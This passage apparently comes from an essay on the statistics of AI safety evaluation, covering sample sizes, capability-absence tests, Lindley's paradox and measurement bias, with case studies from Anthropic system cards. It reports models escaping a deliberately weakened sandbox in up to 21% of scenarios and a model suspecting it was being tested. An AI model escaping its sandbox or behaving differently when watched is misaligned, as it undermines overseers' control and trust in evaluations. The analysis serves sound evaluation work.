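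How much evidence a decision needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts at even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then require a likelihood ratio of 100. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

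Kaur assumes that a benchmark could feasibly include at most 100,000 independent prompts. At that limit, zero failures cannot provide even a 2-to-1 ratio for harm rates below about 0.0014%, and Kaur concludes that developers need other evidence for harms that rare. A developer who generates and scores prompts automatically could exceed the limit. But a million prompts written by one program from a few hundred templates would be equivalent to far fewer independent ones, so the practical limit may not be much higher.

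### A limit is easier to test than an improvement

Kaur calculates the power of eight published test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. For HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, it is 18.7%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 3,679 prompts per model.

These percentages reflect the suites' sample sizes and don't measure their quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither directly measures how often a model gives harmful answers. For a more common harm, with a rate of 8%, four of the eight suites have enough prompts to detect a halving of that rate.

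Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to show that one model's harm rate is below 1%. But 299 is the smallest sample on which any model can pass, and it allows no harmful answers. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of giving none in 299 prompts. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 1,900 prompts, with around a dozen harmful answers allowed. That is still only about a quarter of the 7,358 prompts needed to compare two models.

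### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

A developer may also want to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a secured network. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a threshold test. They derive exact tests, for any number of attempts, of the hypothesis that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. A developer who observes k successes in n independent attempts can use these tests to decide whether to reject that hypothesis. "Absent" therefore means that the success rate is below the threshold.

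Whether a success rate below 1% is reassuring depends on how many times an attacker can try. At 0.9% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 60% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate has to be below about 0.05%, and showing this takes about 5,800 attempts without a success. Repetition helps an attacker less when they can't tell which attempt worked, as might happen with a recipe for a pathogen, than when they get immediate confirmation, as with a hacked server.

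Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power to test the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, a developer cannot show that a success rate is below 1% with 100 attempts, because even if all 100 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 3%.

Running extra attempts after a disappointing result raises the error rate. Suppose a model succeeds once in 299 attempts, so its developer runs another 174 and applies the rule for 473, which allows one success. If the developer always extends the test after a single success, a model exactly at the 1% limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

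A sequential test lets the developer check after every attempt without this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after each result. Suppose the limit is 1% and the developer hopes to show that the true rate is about 0.1%. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio in favour of 0.1% by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. The model passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 1/5.

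A model with no successes passes this test after 332 attempts. A model with an early success fails at once, and one with a later success needs about 255 more failed attempts to offset it. If the true success rate is 1%, the model passes about 4% of the time and the test takes about 149 attempts on average. If the rate is 0.1%, the model passes 89% of the time and the test takes about 370 attempts on average. A fixed-size test needs 473 attempts to give a similar model a 92% chance of passing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving in attempts at up to 40% when the capability is absent. The saving matters most when each attempt is expensive, such as when an agent works on a network for hours.

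They also provide corrections for testing several capabilities at once. With the simplest, the Bonferroni correction, a developer testing ten capabilities uses a significance level of 0.5% for each, which raises the number of attempts required without a single success from 299 to 528 per capability. Such corrections make this test harder to pass, whereas they make it easier to pass under the rule of "no significant worsening".

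A developer needs the correction when it publishes ten separate claims of absence and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is false. It doesn't need the correction if it will release a model only when the model passes all ten tests. A model that is over the limit on any test would then have to pass that test by luck to be released, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

### Better attempts instead of more attempts

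The calculations above treat each prompt as one trial, but skilled testers adapt each prompt to the last answer. Kaur counts a whole series of such prompts as a single trial, even if there are a hundred, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. A second trial requires a different tester, who starts again without the first tester's notes.

One campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of "acceptable" is 0.9/0.1, or 9. To reach the same ratio with fixed prompts, when distinguishing a harm rate of 0.05% from 0.1%, takes about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. But a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a failed attack reassuring, because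 if the team would succeed just as often against acceptable models, its failure is no evidence either way.

To estimate the 90%, a developer has to run the same campaign against a model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against these models. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a campaign failed because the model is safe or because the testing was weak.

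### Counted results in recent system cards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Both releases came with tests that had counted results, but the main claims about dangerous capabilities depend largely on judgement.

The largest published count for Mythos 5.2 is for sandbox escapes, in which a model uses files or passwords outside the restricted environment it is supposed to work in. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 escaped in 3.1% of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.1 in 21%.

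With 1,800 independent scenarios, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.2 runs from about 2.3% to 3.9%. Mythos 5.2 clearly improves on Mythos 5.1, but its difference from Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. Anthropic could make the estimate more precise with more scenarios, but calling the risk "low", as Anthropic did, also requires deciding what escape rate would be too high in a sandbox that testers weakened on purpose. More scenarios of the same kind also couldn't show how the model behaves on real tasks, which don't come from a standard test set, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes. They couldn't rule out that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, either, and Mythos 5.2 expressed that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models.

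Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards that would allow serious misuse, and no indication that the model could develop novel offensive hacking capabilities. To turn either finding into an upper bound, a reader would need to know how many independent testing campaigns were run and how often such campaigns succeed against a model known to be vulnerable.

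### A biological threshold without a number

Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, the capability to help with known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, arguing that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic is comparing the model with an earlier one rather than testing it against a limit, so a long series of modest differences could carry models past the threshold, as in biocreep. The remaining weaknesses are a partial safeguard, since a model over the threshold would presumably not have them.

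Anthropic ran exercises with outside experts for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that 13 of 16 participants in an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report from such exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

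The 95% interval for 13 out of 16 runs from 54% to 96%, and more participants would narrow it. But Anthropic's conclusion depends on whether the model's errors of judgement would stop someone from making a novel weapon, not on whether the true share is 60% or 90%. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but complains that nobody knows which higher number would have changed the decision.

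Sixteen participants would also be too few to show that success is rare. Even if 16 independent attempts all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 17%. These participants worked in teams, so there were fewer than 16 independent attempts.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, want developers to define capability thresholds that experts can measure, and to agree on them while designing the evaluation instead of debating them after the results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why this is difficult. Thresholds can be quite abstract, and nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. A developer could set a numerical limit on the score and test the model with thousands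 of questions, but would still need to argue that the score corresponds to the danger.

### An estimate just below 2

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if AI has doubled the pace of the company's own progress. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Like "no significant worsening found", this statement could be true even if the doubling had happened, because weak measures would miss it.

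For Mythos 5.2, thezvi reports an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits of the model behind the estimate, the acceleration was 2 or more. The estimate passes the observed-rate rule, because 1.88 is below the threshold of 2, but fails the upper-bound rule, because 2.28 is above it. thezvi argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as reached. The interval alone doesn't show whether it was, but when a threshold is precautionary, the developer should have to show that it wasn't reached.

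METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating the same question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Adding more benchmark questions would do little to narrow these intervals. Both estimates measure how fast scores rise from one model to the next, so their precision depends more on the number of models and the months they cover than on the number of questions each model answers. The choice of models also affects the estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

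Even a perfectly precise growth rate would not show how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR attributes most of it to AI. If total progress were 1.9 times as fast and AI accounted for two-thirds of the increase, the acceleration due to AI would be 1.6 times. If AI accounted for all of the increase, it would be 1.9 times. That difference of 0.3 is about as large as the distance from the estimate to either end of Anthropic's interval, and adding benchmark questions would not reduce it.

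Surveys of employees have a similar weakness. In METR's investigation, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. More respondents would give a more precise average of what employees believe, but that average would still be hard to reconcile with benchmark progress that was only 1.9 times as fast. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged a survey of model use to be weak evidence about overall risk. A larger survey would fix only one of the problems it cited, the small sample. The others were the coarse questions, their framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions at all.

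The published wording can also hide how close an estimate is to the limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous.

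Readers cannot check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration. According to the filing, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic based the decision on expected progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Further tests of Mythos 5.2 could have made the 1.88 estimate more precise, but the decision depended on a forecast about models Anthropic had not yet built.

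## What a narrow pass shows at different sample sizes

The Swedish breast-cancer trial passed its non-inferiority test with an upper limit of 1.18 against a margin of 1.20. A candidate model can pass just as narrowly, with a P value barely below 0.05. People disagree about whether such a pass means the same thing with 500 prompts as with 50,000.

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who popularised the 5% level, argued that an accurate P value already makes full allowance for the sample size, so nothing else should influence our judgement (quoted in Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021, *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*). Dennis Lindley argued in 1957 that a 5% result in a small sample is quite different evidence from a 5% result in a large one.

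The two results certainly look different. If the P value stays at 0.05 while the sample grows, the observed difference has to move closer to the edge of the null hypothesis. In the running example, a candidate that narrowly passes the non-inferiority test on 500 prompts scored 0.27 points better than the reference, while one that narrowly passes on 50,000 scored 1.77 points worse. (If the observed difference stayed the same, the P value would fall instead. In an example from Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, an unchanged estimate has a P value of 0.053 with 100 observations and 0.0025 with 300.)

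### Severity depends on the claim

Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos judge results by their severity. In their view, data are good evidence for a claim if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. The severity is that probability. For the claim that the candidate is less than c points worse, a less favourable result means a larger observed difference:

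severity of "d < c" = P(larger observed difference, if d = c) = Φ((c − observed difference)/SE)

The formula sets d equal to c because this is the hardest case. A larger d would make a less favourable result even more likely.

With 2,000 prompts per model, a narrow pass means an observed worsening of 0.87 points, with a standard error of 0.69. This is poor support for the claim that the candidate is less than 1 point worse. If it were truly 1 point worse, the test would have given a less favourable result only 58% of the time ((1 − 0.87)/0.69 ≈ 0.19, and Φ(0.19) ≈ 0.58).

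| Prompts per model | Observed difference in a narrow pass | Severity of "less than 1 point worse" | "Less than 1.5 points worse" | "Less than 2 points worse" | "Less than 3 points worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.27 points better | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.991 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 points worse | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 points worse | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.95 | almost 1 |
| 50,000 | 1.77 points worse | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | almost 1 |

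Fisher is right about the claim at the margin, "less than 2 points worse", because a narrow pass supports it equally well at every sample size. For stronger claims, such as "less than 1 point worse", a narrow pass is weaker evidence when the test uses more prompts. On 10,000 prompts it is good evidence against that claim, because the opposite claim has a severity of about 0.95. More prompts do strengthen the evidence for weaker claims, such as "less than 3 points worse".

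The severity of the claim "less than 1 point worse" is 1 minus the P value from testing the null hypothesis "at least 1 point worse", not the probability that the claim is true. A reader could therefore get the same figures from ordinary tests with different margins. Severity is useful because calculating it makes people check the claim they want to make, which is often stronger than the one the developer tested.

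### Mountains out of molehills

In *Fallacies of Rejection, Nouvelle Cuisine, and assorted New Monsters*, Mayo describes what she calls the "mountains out of molehills" fallacy, which is to assume that, at the same P value, a rejection from a larger sample indicates a bigger effect. In 1963 Rosenthal and Gaito found that psychologists had more confidence in a result at a given P value when the sample was larger. But a larger sample makes a test more sensitive, and a smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast is a poorer sign of a house fire than a less sensitive alarm.

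The same mistake is possible with a superiority test. If a candidate narrowly passes, the severity of the claim "at least 1 point better" is 0.82 on 500 prompts, 0.58 on 2,000 and 0.05 on 10,000. These values are the same as in the non-inferiority test because the claim is again 1 point from the edge of the null hypothesis.

The psychologists' instinct makes more sense for someone who knows only that a test passed, because most passes on large samples are not narrow. If a safety method really cuts the harm rate by 2 percentage points, the observed improvement on 10,000 prompts will be around 6.5 standard errors, so a result of 1.7 standard errors would be very surprising.

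Lakens (2015), in the blog post *How a p-value between 0.04-0.05 equals...*, calculates how often p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05 with and without a real effect. If there is no effect, 1% do. If there is an effect and the test has 50% power to detect it, 3.8% do. At 95% power only 1.1% do, so a p-value in this range hardly distinguishes the two possibilities. Above about 96% power, such a p-value is more likely if there is no effect.

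In the running example, a one-sided P value between 0.04 and 0.05 on 500 prompts is about 4 times as probable if the method cuts harm by 2 points as if it changes nothing. On 2,000 prompts, it is twice as probable. On 5,000 prompts, it is instead about 15 times as probable if the method changes nothing. One of Lakens's readers objected that studies in social psychology almost never have 95% power, so psychologists needn't worry much about this reversal. Developers have more reason to worry, because they can generate thousands of prompts automatically.

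Researchers with very large samples often ignore the size of an effect. Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, surveyed large-sample research on information systems and found that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low P value and the direction of the effect. Spanos discusses an economics paper with 24.7 million observations that reported an effect of 0.004, with a standard error of 0.002 and a P value of 0.045. He calculates that the largest effect the data support at a severity of 0.977 is 0.0000001.

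That example is less convincing than it looks. An estimate two standard errors from zero supports an effect of at least about zero at that severity, whether the sample is 25 million or a few hundred. At a severity of 0.8, the same data support an effect of at least 0.0023. Whether an effect of that size is trivial depends on what the researchers were measuring.

### Lindley's paradox

Lindley compared the hypothesis of exactly no difference with the hypothesis of some difference of unknown size. In what is now called Lindley's paradox, if the P value stays fixed at any level while the sample grows, the data will eventually favour "exactly no difference", and their support for it will increase without limit.

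Wagenmakers and Ly show that the statistician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had already explained it in the 1930s and had come across a real example. In 12,319 observations of Venus, one feature of the planet's orbit differed from its expected value by 3.5 standard errors (P = 0.0004). A genuine discrepancy would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. But Jeffreys calculated that the data favoured "no discrepancy" by about 6 to 1.

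Jeffreys's measure, now called the Bayes factor, is a likelihood ratio in which a hypothesis can cover many values. It averages over them, using a prior distribution that states how probable each value was before the data. Suppose that, if there is a difference, d has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Write σ² for the variance per trial, so that the standard error is σ/√n. With no difference, the estimate has variance σ²/n. With a difference, it has variance σ²/n + τ². Dividing the heights of the two normal curves at an estimate z standard errors from zero gives:

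Bayes factor for zero = √(1 + r) × exp(−(z²/2) × r/(1 + r)), where r = nτ²/σ²

If z stays at 1.96, the two-sided 5% level, the exponential part levels off at 0.147 as the sample grows, but the square root keeps growing. In the running example, σ² is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. The table assumes a prior standard deviation (τ) of 2 percentage points.

| Prompts per model | r | Just-significant difference | Bayes factor |
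|---|---|---|---|
| 238 | 1 | 3.9 points | 1.8 to 1 against zero |
| 500 | 2.1 | 2.7 points | about 2 to 1 against zero |
| 10,000 | 42 | 0.60 points | even |
| 50,000 | 211 | 0.27 points | about 2 to 1 for zero |
| 2,375,000 | 10,000 | 0.04 points | 15 to 1 for zero |

Jeffreys explained the result as a choice between coincidences. If a real difference could have been anywhere within several points of zero, it would be remarkable for it to lie within a few hundredths of a point. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches* (2019) shows that the paradox also occurs when the alternative allows differences in only one direction. If the safety method can only reduce harm, a narrow pass on the one-sided superiority test favors a real reduction over zero by 2.6 to 1 on 500 prompts, but favors zero by 2 to 1 on 50,000.

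The statistician Jack Good used a simpler example with no prior distribution, which Wagenmakers and Ly adapt to a bag of ten balls. The null hypothesis is that five are white. If balls are drawn with replacement, getting 120 white in 200 draws, 429 in 780, or 9,690 in 19,000 gives a P value of about 0.006 each time. The first result favours six white balls over five by 56 to 1, the second favours both about equally, and the third, with 51% white, overwhelmingly favours five. A defender of significance tests could reply that, with so few possible bags, one should compare them directly instead of calculating a P value.

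### Objections to the paradox

*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) argues that z cannot stay fixed as the sample grows if the null hypothesis is false. A candidate that is truly 1 point better will score about 7 standard errors better on 50,000 prompts. A barely significant result in a test this large is therefore likely only if the true difference is zero or very small.

Spanos (2019), in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, objects that the probability of "no difference" approaches 1 whether or not that hypothesis is true, and concludes that the argument assumes its conclusion. The formula doesn't need that assumption, but it can give "no difference" a high probability when a tiny difference exists. On 2.4 million prompts, that would mean overlooking a difference of about 0.04 points, which few developers would mind.

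Spanos has a better objection, using an example from the statistician Mervyn Stone. A theory predicts that exactly 20% of particle collisions will be of type A, and physicists observe 106,298 in 527,135, or 20.165%. The P value is 0.0027, but the Bayes factor favours the theory by 8 to 1 if every other percentage was equally likely beforehand. Spanos points out that the same method gives even more support to other values close to 20%, and that the observed 20.165% has 89 times as much support as the prediction. So the Bayes factor shows that 20% fits much better than a typical value between 0% and 100%, but not that it fits better than nearby values.

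The answer also depends on the prior. If the developer expected differences of about 0.2 points instead of 2, a just-significant result on 50,000 prompts would favour a real difference by about 2 to 1. If the prior is spread evenly over an unlimited range, the Bayes factor favours zero difference infinitely strongly, whatever the data. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, treats the paradox partly as a warning against using such priors in tests.

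Maurice Bartlett suggested in 1957 that researchers who collect large samples probably expect small effects, so the prior should become narrower as the sample grows. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors for which the sample size makes no difference. Wagenmakers and Ly object that under Bartlett's proposal no amount of data could strongly support the null hypothesis. They add that researchers also collect large samples because data are cheap, and this is often why developers do.

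### Could two models have exactly the same harm rate?

George Casella and Roger Berger argued in 1987 that giving a single value a large share of the prior probability biases the analysis towards that value. Most experimenters want to know the direction of an effect, so they need to compare "better" with "no better". With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the candidate is no better equals the one-sided P value, so after a narrow pass on the superiority test it is 5% at every sample size. With a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 9% on 500 prompts and 5% on 50,000.

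This answer is compatible with Lindley's. Wagenmakers and Ly construct results from samples of 20, 82 and 332 observations. In all three, a positive effect is 48 times as probable as a negative one, but the Bayes factor for "some effect" against "no effect" is 2 in the smallest sample, 1 in the next and 0.5 in the largest. The largest sample therefore suggests that any effect is probably positive, but that there may well be none.

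The choice depends on what changed between the two models. If a developer runs the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training) on new hardware that reproduces every calculation, the true difference is exactly zero. A developer who is 90% sure that the true difference is zero, and then finds a just-significant difference on 50,000 prompts, should become about 95% sure that it is zero under the table's assumptions. If the new hardware rounds numbers differently, some answers may change, but a prior concentrated on zero could still be a good approximation.

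The difference between a retrained model and the original will almost never be exactly zero. But Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the paradox requires only that one hypothesis concentrate its probability more tightly around zero than the other. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) likewise finds that the effect extends to a narrow interval around zero.

Suppose a retrained model's shift is either negligible, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, or substantial, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A just-significant difference on 500 prompts favours "substantial" by about 2 to 1. On 50,000 prompts it favours "negligible" by 3.4 to 1, and on 2.4 million by 18 to 1. With 2.4 million prompts, the observed difference is only 0.04 points, and a difference that small, measured that precisely, is good evidence that the shift is negligible. The ratio in favour of "negligible"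 cannot exceed 20 to 1 at any sample size.

### Lowering the significance level as the sample grows

If a P value of 0.05 means less in a large sample, developers could require a smaller P value when the sample is large. Egon Pearson, who helped develop the theory of significance tests, called this "quite legitimate" in 1953, and the econometrician Edward Leamer later made a similar case. Good proposed multiplying the P value by √(n/100), up to a maximum of 0.5. A P value of 0.05 then counts as 0.11 on 500 prompts and 0.5 on 10,000. On 50,000 prompts, a P value would have to be about 0.002 to count as 0.05.

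*Justify Your Alpha* (Maier and Lakens, 2022) describes two approaches, one of which is to choose the significance level that balances the two error rates or minimizes their combined rate. In the running example, when the test is meant to distinguish a 2-point cut in harm from no change, the sum of the two error rates is smallest at a level of 23% with 500 prompts, 7% with 2,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. At all three sizes, the candidate passes if it scores at least 1 point better, so lowering the significance level here is an indirect way of requiring a minimum improvement.

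Their other approach is to lower the significance level as the sample grows, which prevents Lindley's paradox. Lakens and Maier (2025) provide software for both approaches in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*. Under the assumptions of the Bayes factor table, a significant result never favours zero if the two-sided level is at most 2% on 50,000 prompts and 0.24% on 2.4 million. The required level falls slowly, which helps explain why Jeffreys told Fisher that they would disagree about a particular result only "once in a blue moon".

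Spanos considers such rules of thumb helpful but ad hoc. Some of them push the significance level close to zero when there are more than 10,000 observations, and power depends on more than the number of observations. For example, 10,000 prompts with a harm rate of 5% give the same standard error as about 2,100 prompts with a harm rate of 1%, but Good's rule corrects them very differently. The objection about power is weaker against Maier and Lakens's first approach, which takes power into account.

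A stricter significance level also doesn't stop people from exaggerating a narrow pass. If a candidate narrowly passes the non-inferiority test on 10,000 prompts at the 0.5% level, the claim that it is less than 1 point worse still has a severity of only 0.25.

### Where the camps agree

The three approaches disagree most about a barely significant difference from zero, but they largely agree about a narrow pass on a non-inferiority test, because nobody has reason to believe a candidate is exactly 2 points worse. With a flat prior, the probability that the candidate is less than 1 point worse is 82% after a narrow pass on 500 prompts, 58% after one on 2,000 and 5% after one on 10,000. The severity figures are the same. Mayo and Spanos would not call them probabilities that the claim is true, but they would draw the same practical conclusion.

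Suppose one candidate narrowly passes on 500 prompts and another on 50,000, in separate tests against the same reference model. With a flat prior, there is a 93% chance that the candidate tested on 500 prompts is less harmful than the other. For someone who considers exactly no difference from the reference a serious possibility, the smaller test slightly supports it, by about 1.7 to 1, while the larger test is overwhelming evidence against it. But the candidate tested on 500 prompts also has about a 2% chance of being more than 2.5 points worse than the reference, and the other has almost no chance of being that much worse. A developer who mainly fears a large worsening might therefore prefer the candidate tested on 50,000 prompts, even though it is probably more harmful.

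A reader needs the observed difference and its standard error, as well as the P value, to make any of these comparisons. Jeffreys complained in 1937 that published work often left out even the number of observations.

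## Errors that more trials do not remove

A standard error covers only chance error and leaves out systematic error, or bias. For example, a scoring program that overlooks some of the candidate's harmful answers makes the candidate look better in every test, by about the same amount on 50,000 prompts as on 500.

Suppose bias makes the candidate look 0.5 points better than it is. A candidate that is truly 2 points worse will then look 1.5 points worse on average. If b is the size of the bias, a candidate exactly at the margin passes the non-inferiority test with probability:

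P(pass at the margin) = Φ(b/SE − 1.645)

Without bias, a candidate whose true deficit equals the non-inferiority margin has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test at every sample size. Suppose instead that measurement bias favors the candidate by 0.5 points. With 10,000 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.308 points, so the bias is 1.62 standard errors and the candidate passes with probability Φ(−0.02), or 49%.

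| Prompts per model | Chance that a candidate 2 points worse passes, bias of 0.1 points | Same, bias of 0.5 points | Likelihood ratio of a pass, "no worse" against "2 points worse", bias of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6% | 10% | 5.7 |
| 2,000 | 7% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 50,000 | 18% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

Without bias, the likelihood ratio in the last column would rise to 20 and stay there. With a half-point bias, it peaks at about 6.4 near 1,000 prompts and then falls to 1. Someone who starts at even odds between "no worse" and "2 points worse" should still be at about even odds after a pass on 50,000 prompts.

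The estimate itself does improve with more data. Its typical total error, √(SE² + b²), falls from about 1.5 points on 500 prompts to 0.52 on 50,000. But it can't fall below 0.5, so even with millions of prompts the estimate is no more accurate than an unbiased one from 3,800 prompts per model. The large test is really a precise test of a 2.5-point margin, which the developer reports as a 2-point margin. (A developer who can put a limit on the bias can allow for it in advance.)

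Bias can also make an acceptable candidate fail. On 50,000 prompts, a candidate that is 1.6 points worse than the baseline should pass about 90% of the time. If bias makes it look 2.1 points worse, it passes only about 1% of the time.

Some errors almost cancel out when a test compares two models. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of each model's harmless answers, both measured harm rates rise by about the same amount and the difference between them hardly changes. A threshold test measures only one model, so the error stays in the result.

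### Why a bigger sample cannot compensate

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of any sample average as the product of three terms:

error = c × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of whatever is being measured. The term c is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person ends up in the sample. Random sampling keeps c to around 1/√N, which cancels the effect of the population's size and leaves the standard error. When people select themselves, c usually doesn't shrink as N grows, and the error can be many times the standard error.

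Meng's main example of how more data can make people surer of a wrong answer is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a c of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning his supporters were very slightly less likely to be recorded as such. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with that same tendency, and that true support was 50%. The error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The standard error for a random sample of that size is 0.033 points, so the error would be about 76 standard errors. The 2.3 million answers would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

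Nobody can estimate c from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people missing from it. Meng could estimate c only because officials later counted the votes. A developer has a similar problem if a judge overlooks a certain kind of harmful answer. Running more prompts past the same judge produces more overlooked answers and no sign that they exist.

### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among US adults with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

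| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a week | 4.2 points |

According to Harvard (2021), the Delphi–Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults were vaccinated, when the official figure was 53%. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April its 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official figures may be slightly wrong, but even if they were off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook estimate would still be 14 to 20 percentage points too high. The small Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

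The Delphi–Facebook survey recruited Facebook users and did not adjust its results for education. People without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census survey adjusted for education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high. Correcting known imbalances may therefore leave most of the bias in place.

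A test's flaws may not cancel out when a developer uses it to compare two models. The Delphi–Facebook survey's errors didn't reliably cancel out in comparisons, even though its organisers said it was meant for comparisons over time and between places and groups, and advised caution about its overall levels. Its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the increase in vaccination as well as the level. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official ranking in March (a rank correlation of 0.31), though much better in May (0.78).

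A comment quoted in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the paradox entirely to error bars that cover sampling error instead of total error. That is right, but calculating total error requires knowing roughly how large the bias is.

Bias can come from the statistical method as well as from the data. *Minor Issues Escalated to Critical Levels in Large Samples* (2024) simulates two common violations of the assumptions behind standard tests and finds that they lead to false conclusions as samples grow. It recommends comparing the real result with results from randomly shuffled data, which share the same flaws. Shuffling wouldn't help with a judge that favours one model. Because it mixes up the two models' answers, it removes the favouritism from the shuffled data but not from the real data, which still seem to show a difference.

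### Where bias enters a model test

A half-point bias is easy to produce. Suppose the reference has a harm rate of 5% and the candidate 7%. If the test records every harmful answer from the reference but misses one in 14 from the candidate, the measured difference is 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.

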